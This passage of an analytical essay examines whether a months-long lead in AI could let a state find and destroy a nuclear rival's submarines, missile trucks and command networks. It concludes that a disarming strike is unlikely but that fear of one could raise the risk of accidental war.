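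Faster research could prove these forecasts wrong. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. Navies would then have a century's worth of advances by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and say nobody can yet estimate the real effect. Faster research would not remove the trade-off between detecting faint signals and avoiding false alarms, but it might produce a new kind of sensor that picked up a clearer signal.

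AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. American satellites probably already collect more images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. But even a defender whose AI is months or years behind can cover roads with netting, build decoys, and move launchers at night or under cloud.

Destroying the rival's command network may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. The attackers could not test their software on the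 real network, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

Missile defence may have to track hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under 30 minutes. The attacker can add decoys, which often cost much less than the extra interceptors needed to counter them.

### Why destroying most of an arsenal may not be enough

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be catastrophic. An attacker also has to hit everything at almost the same moment, before the survivors can fire. If a rival has 100 missile trucks and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker will destroy all 100 only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

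Experts disagree about whether a strike has to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons to be useful. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that is right, AI could be valuable without making a perfect strike possible, because a president who expected to lose fewer cities could make more believable threats. But how many cities a president would risk is a political judgment that a better AI model cannot settle.

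The president would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks what would happen if officials told the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to believe that it had identified every decoy, and nobody could test this by rehearsing the attack. AI may also make decoys better. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) summarises RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", helping states deceive each other and so preserving deterrence. Truman chose not to attack the Soviet Union even when it had no atomic bombs, whereas a president today would also have to accept the risk that the AI had missed some of China's several hundred weapons.

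### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

The United States has had such a window before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy could often track Soviet missile submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten America. The United States laid underwater microphones there, which picked up noisy Soviet submarines from hundreds of miles away. It then sent aircraft and its own submarines to pinpoint them.

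As Soviet submar ​ine missiles gained range in the 1980s, the submarines carrying them stayed in protected waters near home. The US Navy tracked them with microphones towed behind ships and intelligence from tapped Soviet cables. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* quotes the US Pacific Fleet's commander in the mid-1980s as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". A secret 1983 government study suggested that, on generous assumptions, a new American missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

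Even so, the United States never dominated the Soviet Union through this advantage. Winter-Levy says it was never good enough for a disarming strike, because the navy would have had to find every submarine while other forces destroyed the silos and the rest of the arsenal. The advantage also lasted many years, far longer than the present lead in AI. It may have made American leaders more confident in a crisis, but they still had to treat the Soviet Union as a country that could destroy theirs.

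Repeating this against China would be hard. The US Navy had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. A retired naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis, although they are noisier than Russia's.

### How cheap engineering might break deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI could overcome these obstacles by making military hardware much cheaper. In his view, a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, software and paperwork for satellites and missiles, cutting the cost of developing and making them to about a tenth.

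His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to stop it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, every dollar spent on attack forces the defender to spend ten. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender spends ten cents. Assuming one interceptor per missile, the cost of stopping 100 missiles changes like this:

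| Price of an interceptor | Cost of 100 missiles | Cost of stopping them |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $10 million |

A tenfold saving would only make the two sides' costs equal. The interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $100,000. Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies make a saving that large look difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of their spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for free. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper, since much of their price is also engineering. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

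The leading state would then have to build several enormous systems. Radar satellites would search for missile trucks and submarine wakes, while laser satellites would search for submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would track the submarines they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would wait in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, which Pimpale thinks might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

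America's current missile defence is far too small to stop a retaliatory strike from even one surviving submarine, which could launch dozens of warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping all of them.

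In his longer analysis, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion, a small fraction of annual American defence spending. His estimate assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At $1,600, the launches alone would cost $160 billion.

The simple cost comparison also leaves out that interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to reach a missile when it takes off. In Pimpale's example, the defender needs 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile launched from the same place at about the same time. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, each extra missile in a salvo would cost the defender another $2 billion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, which would still cost about $320 million at the same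 price.

Pimpale acknowledges that salvos are a problem, but argues that the defence would face only the few missiles left after a successful first strike, and that cheaper ground-based interceptors would stop some of those. His plan therefore depends on finding nearly all the submarines first.

### Projects that take years and a lead of months

Even if the costs fell as far as Pimpale expects, he estimates that submarine detection would take two to four years to build and missile defence three to five. Once a state had a large enough lead in AI, he thinks it would need two to five years to be able to disarm a rival, far longer than the American lead of three to eight months.

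A lasting lead would help, because the leader would have better AI engineers throughout the project. But if it stayed seven months ahead during a three-year project, its rival would spend the last 29 months with AI at least as good as the leader's was at the start. The rival would also only need to keep enough weapons safe to retaliate, not build the same satellites and interceptors.

The rival would also see much of the construction, because nobody can hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the purpose of laser satellites designed to find submarines would be obvious. China could build more missiles and decoys, keep more submarines at sea, or prepare to attack the satellites. Pimpale estimates that covering remote roads to hide missile trucks would take weeks to months. A Center for Global Security Research (2026) summary of a 2025 workshop concludes that leaders in Moscow and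 Beijing generally think the nuclear balance is shifting in their favour. They have been adapting their forces so that they can still retaliate as American precision weapons and missile defences improve.

Pimpale replies that a state with much better AI could answer each countermeasure more cheaply, and faster than its rival could produce the next. That may be true of a very large lead. He acknowledges that the smaller the lead, the harder it is to gain a decisive advantage. He expects one country to pull away because AI will help develop better AI and governments will guard research more closely. His argument is therefore about a short lead that has already grown into a long one.

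### Routes that might be faster

A better model could analyse satellite images, intercepted messages and sonar recordings that a state already collects. This would need no new factories, and a rival might not notice it. Winter-Levy thinks such a sudden improvement could open a more serious window of opportunity than a huge construction programme, because the rival would not know to respond. The submarine studies suggest that software alone would not find every submarine, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much useful information their files already contain.

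Hacking could also be quick. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over a rival's early-warning system outright, but that it might confuse the system or make its operators doubt what they saw. A delay of minutes could help an attacker whose missiles were already close, but it would not stop a hidden submarine from firing later.

A surprise attack in peacetime would make the search easier. China and Russia usually keep their missile trucks in garrisons and only some of their submarines at sea, so the attacker would have to find just a few submarines. But Pimpale says several armed services would need months to prepare such an attack. If the rival noticed, it could send its trucks and submarines out of their bases and make the search much harder again. A state with a seven-month lead might spend most of it getting ready.

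All of these routes would be more dangerous if AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say that progress this fast "could really change the calculus" on deterrence, depending on whether the leader can turn it into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. They want governments to prepare for this even if it seems improbable. But they expect that the leader would still have to test its systems, change its plans and persuade a president to act, and that AI would still be bound by the laws of physics. Geist argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

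A disarming strike within a lead of months therefore looks very unlikely. It would take a software breakthrough that found almost every weapon, needed no new hardware and stayed secret until the attack.

### The danger of a window that never opens

Fear of such a breakthrough could do harm even if nobody achieved it. A government that thought its weapons might soon become vulnerable could build more of them, or plan to fire them as soon as its sensors reported incoming missiles. Early-warning systems have produced false alarms, and leaders with less time to check them would be more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

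Other precautions have similar risks. Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the United States might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. More countries might also build systems like Dead Hand that fire automatically. Both would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. Even driving missile trucks faster raises the risk of an accident.

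These reactions depend on what a government believes about its rival's AI, which it cannot easily observe. China could count interceptors in orbit, but it could not see whether an American model had become much better at reading sonar recordings. If Chinese military planners assumed that it had, they might put their forces on higher alert in response to an ability the United States did not have. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond.

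A lead of a few months might be enough to cause such fears, particularly if American officials described it as a path to dominance. Lalwani recommends that governments be careful about describing AI as a race to a wonder weapon. Existing agreements offer little reassurance, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals, and that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since then.

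### What a lead could still win

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival, territory and government much better than its smaller interests, because the threat to use them is more believable when the stakes are that high. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since few people believed that the United States would risk its own cities to defend it.

A state with better AI could therefore gain a lot without attacking a nuclear rival directly. It could steal secrets, strengthen its defences or help a partner win a proxy war against a side the rival backed. Goldstein and Salib think a country with a large AI lead would win more proxy wars and might start more of them. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea if China led in AI. Their example assumes an overwhelming lead. With a lead of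 a few months, the side with better AI would have to win before its rival could supply its own partner with similar tools, and the war in Ukraine shows how quickly both sides can copy cheap drones.

The leader could also press for many small concessions, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state doing this with conventional military superiority, propaganda and hard-to-trace cyberattacks. This is risky because nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke nuclear retaliation. Taiwan is the obvious case, because American leaders might see a dispute over it as limited while China's leaders saw it as a threat to their rule.

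Economic strength has not been enough to force nuclear-armed states to give way on what matters most to them. Winter-Levy notes that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have little leverage over it. A few months' lead in AI would add much less to American power than an economic advantage of that size.

The same lead would be easier to use against a state that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for it. The leader could strike that state's forces without risking its own cities, and might need only a modest advantage to win a battle or destroy a weapons programme. But the leader would usually have been much stronger than such a state already, so AI might make victory faster or easier without changing who won. Even a large advantage does not guarantee a conclusive victory, as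 the war with Iran showed.
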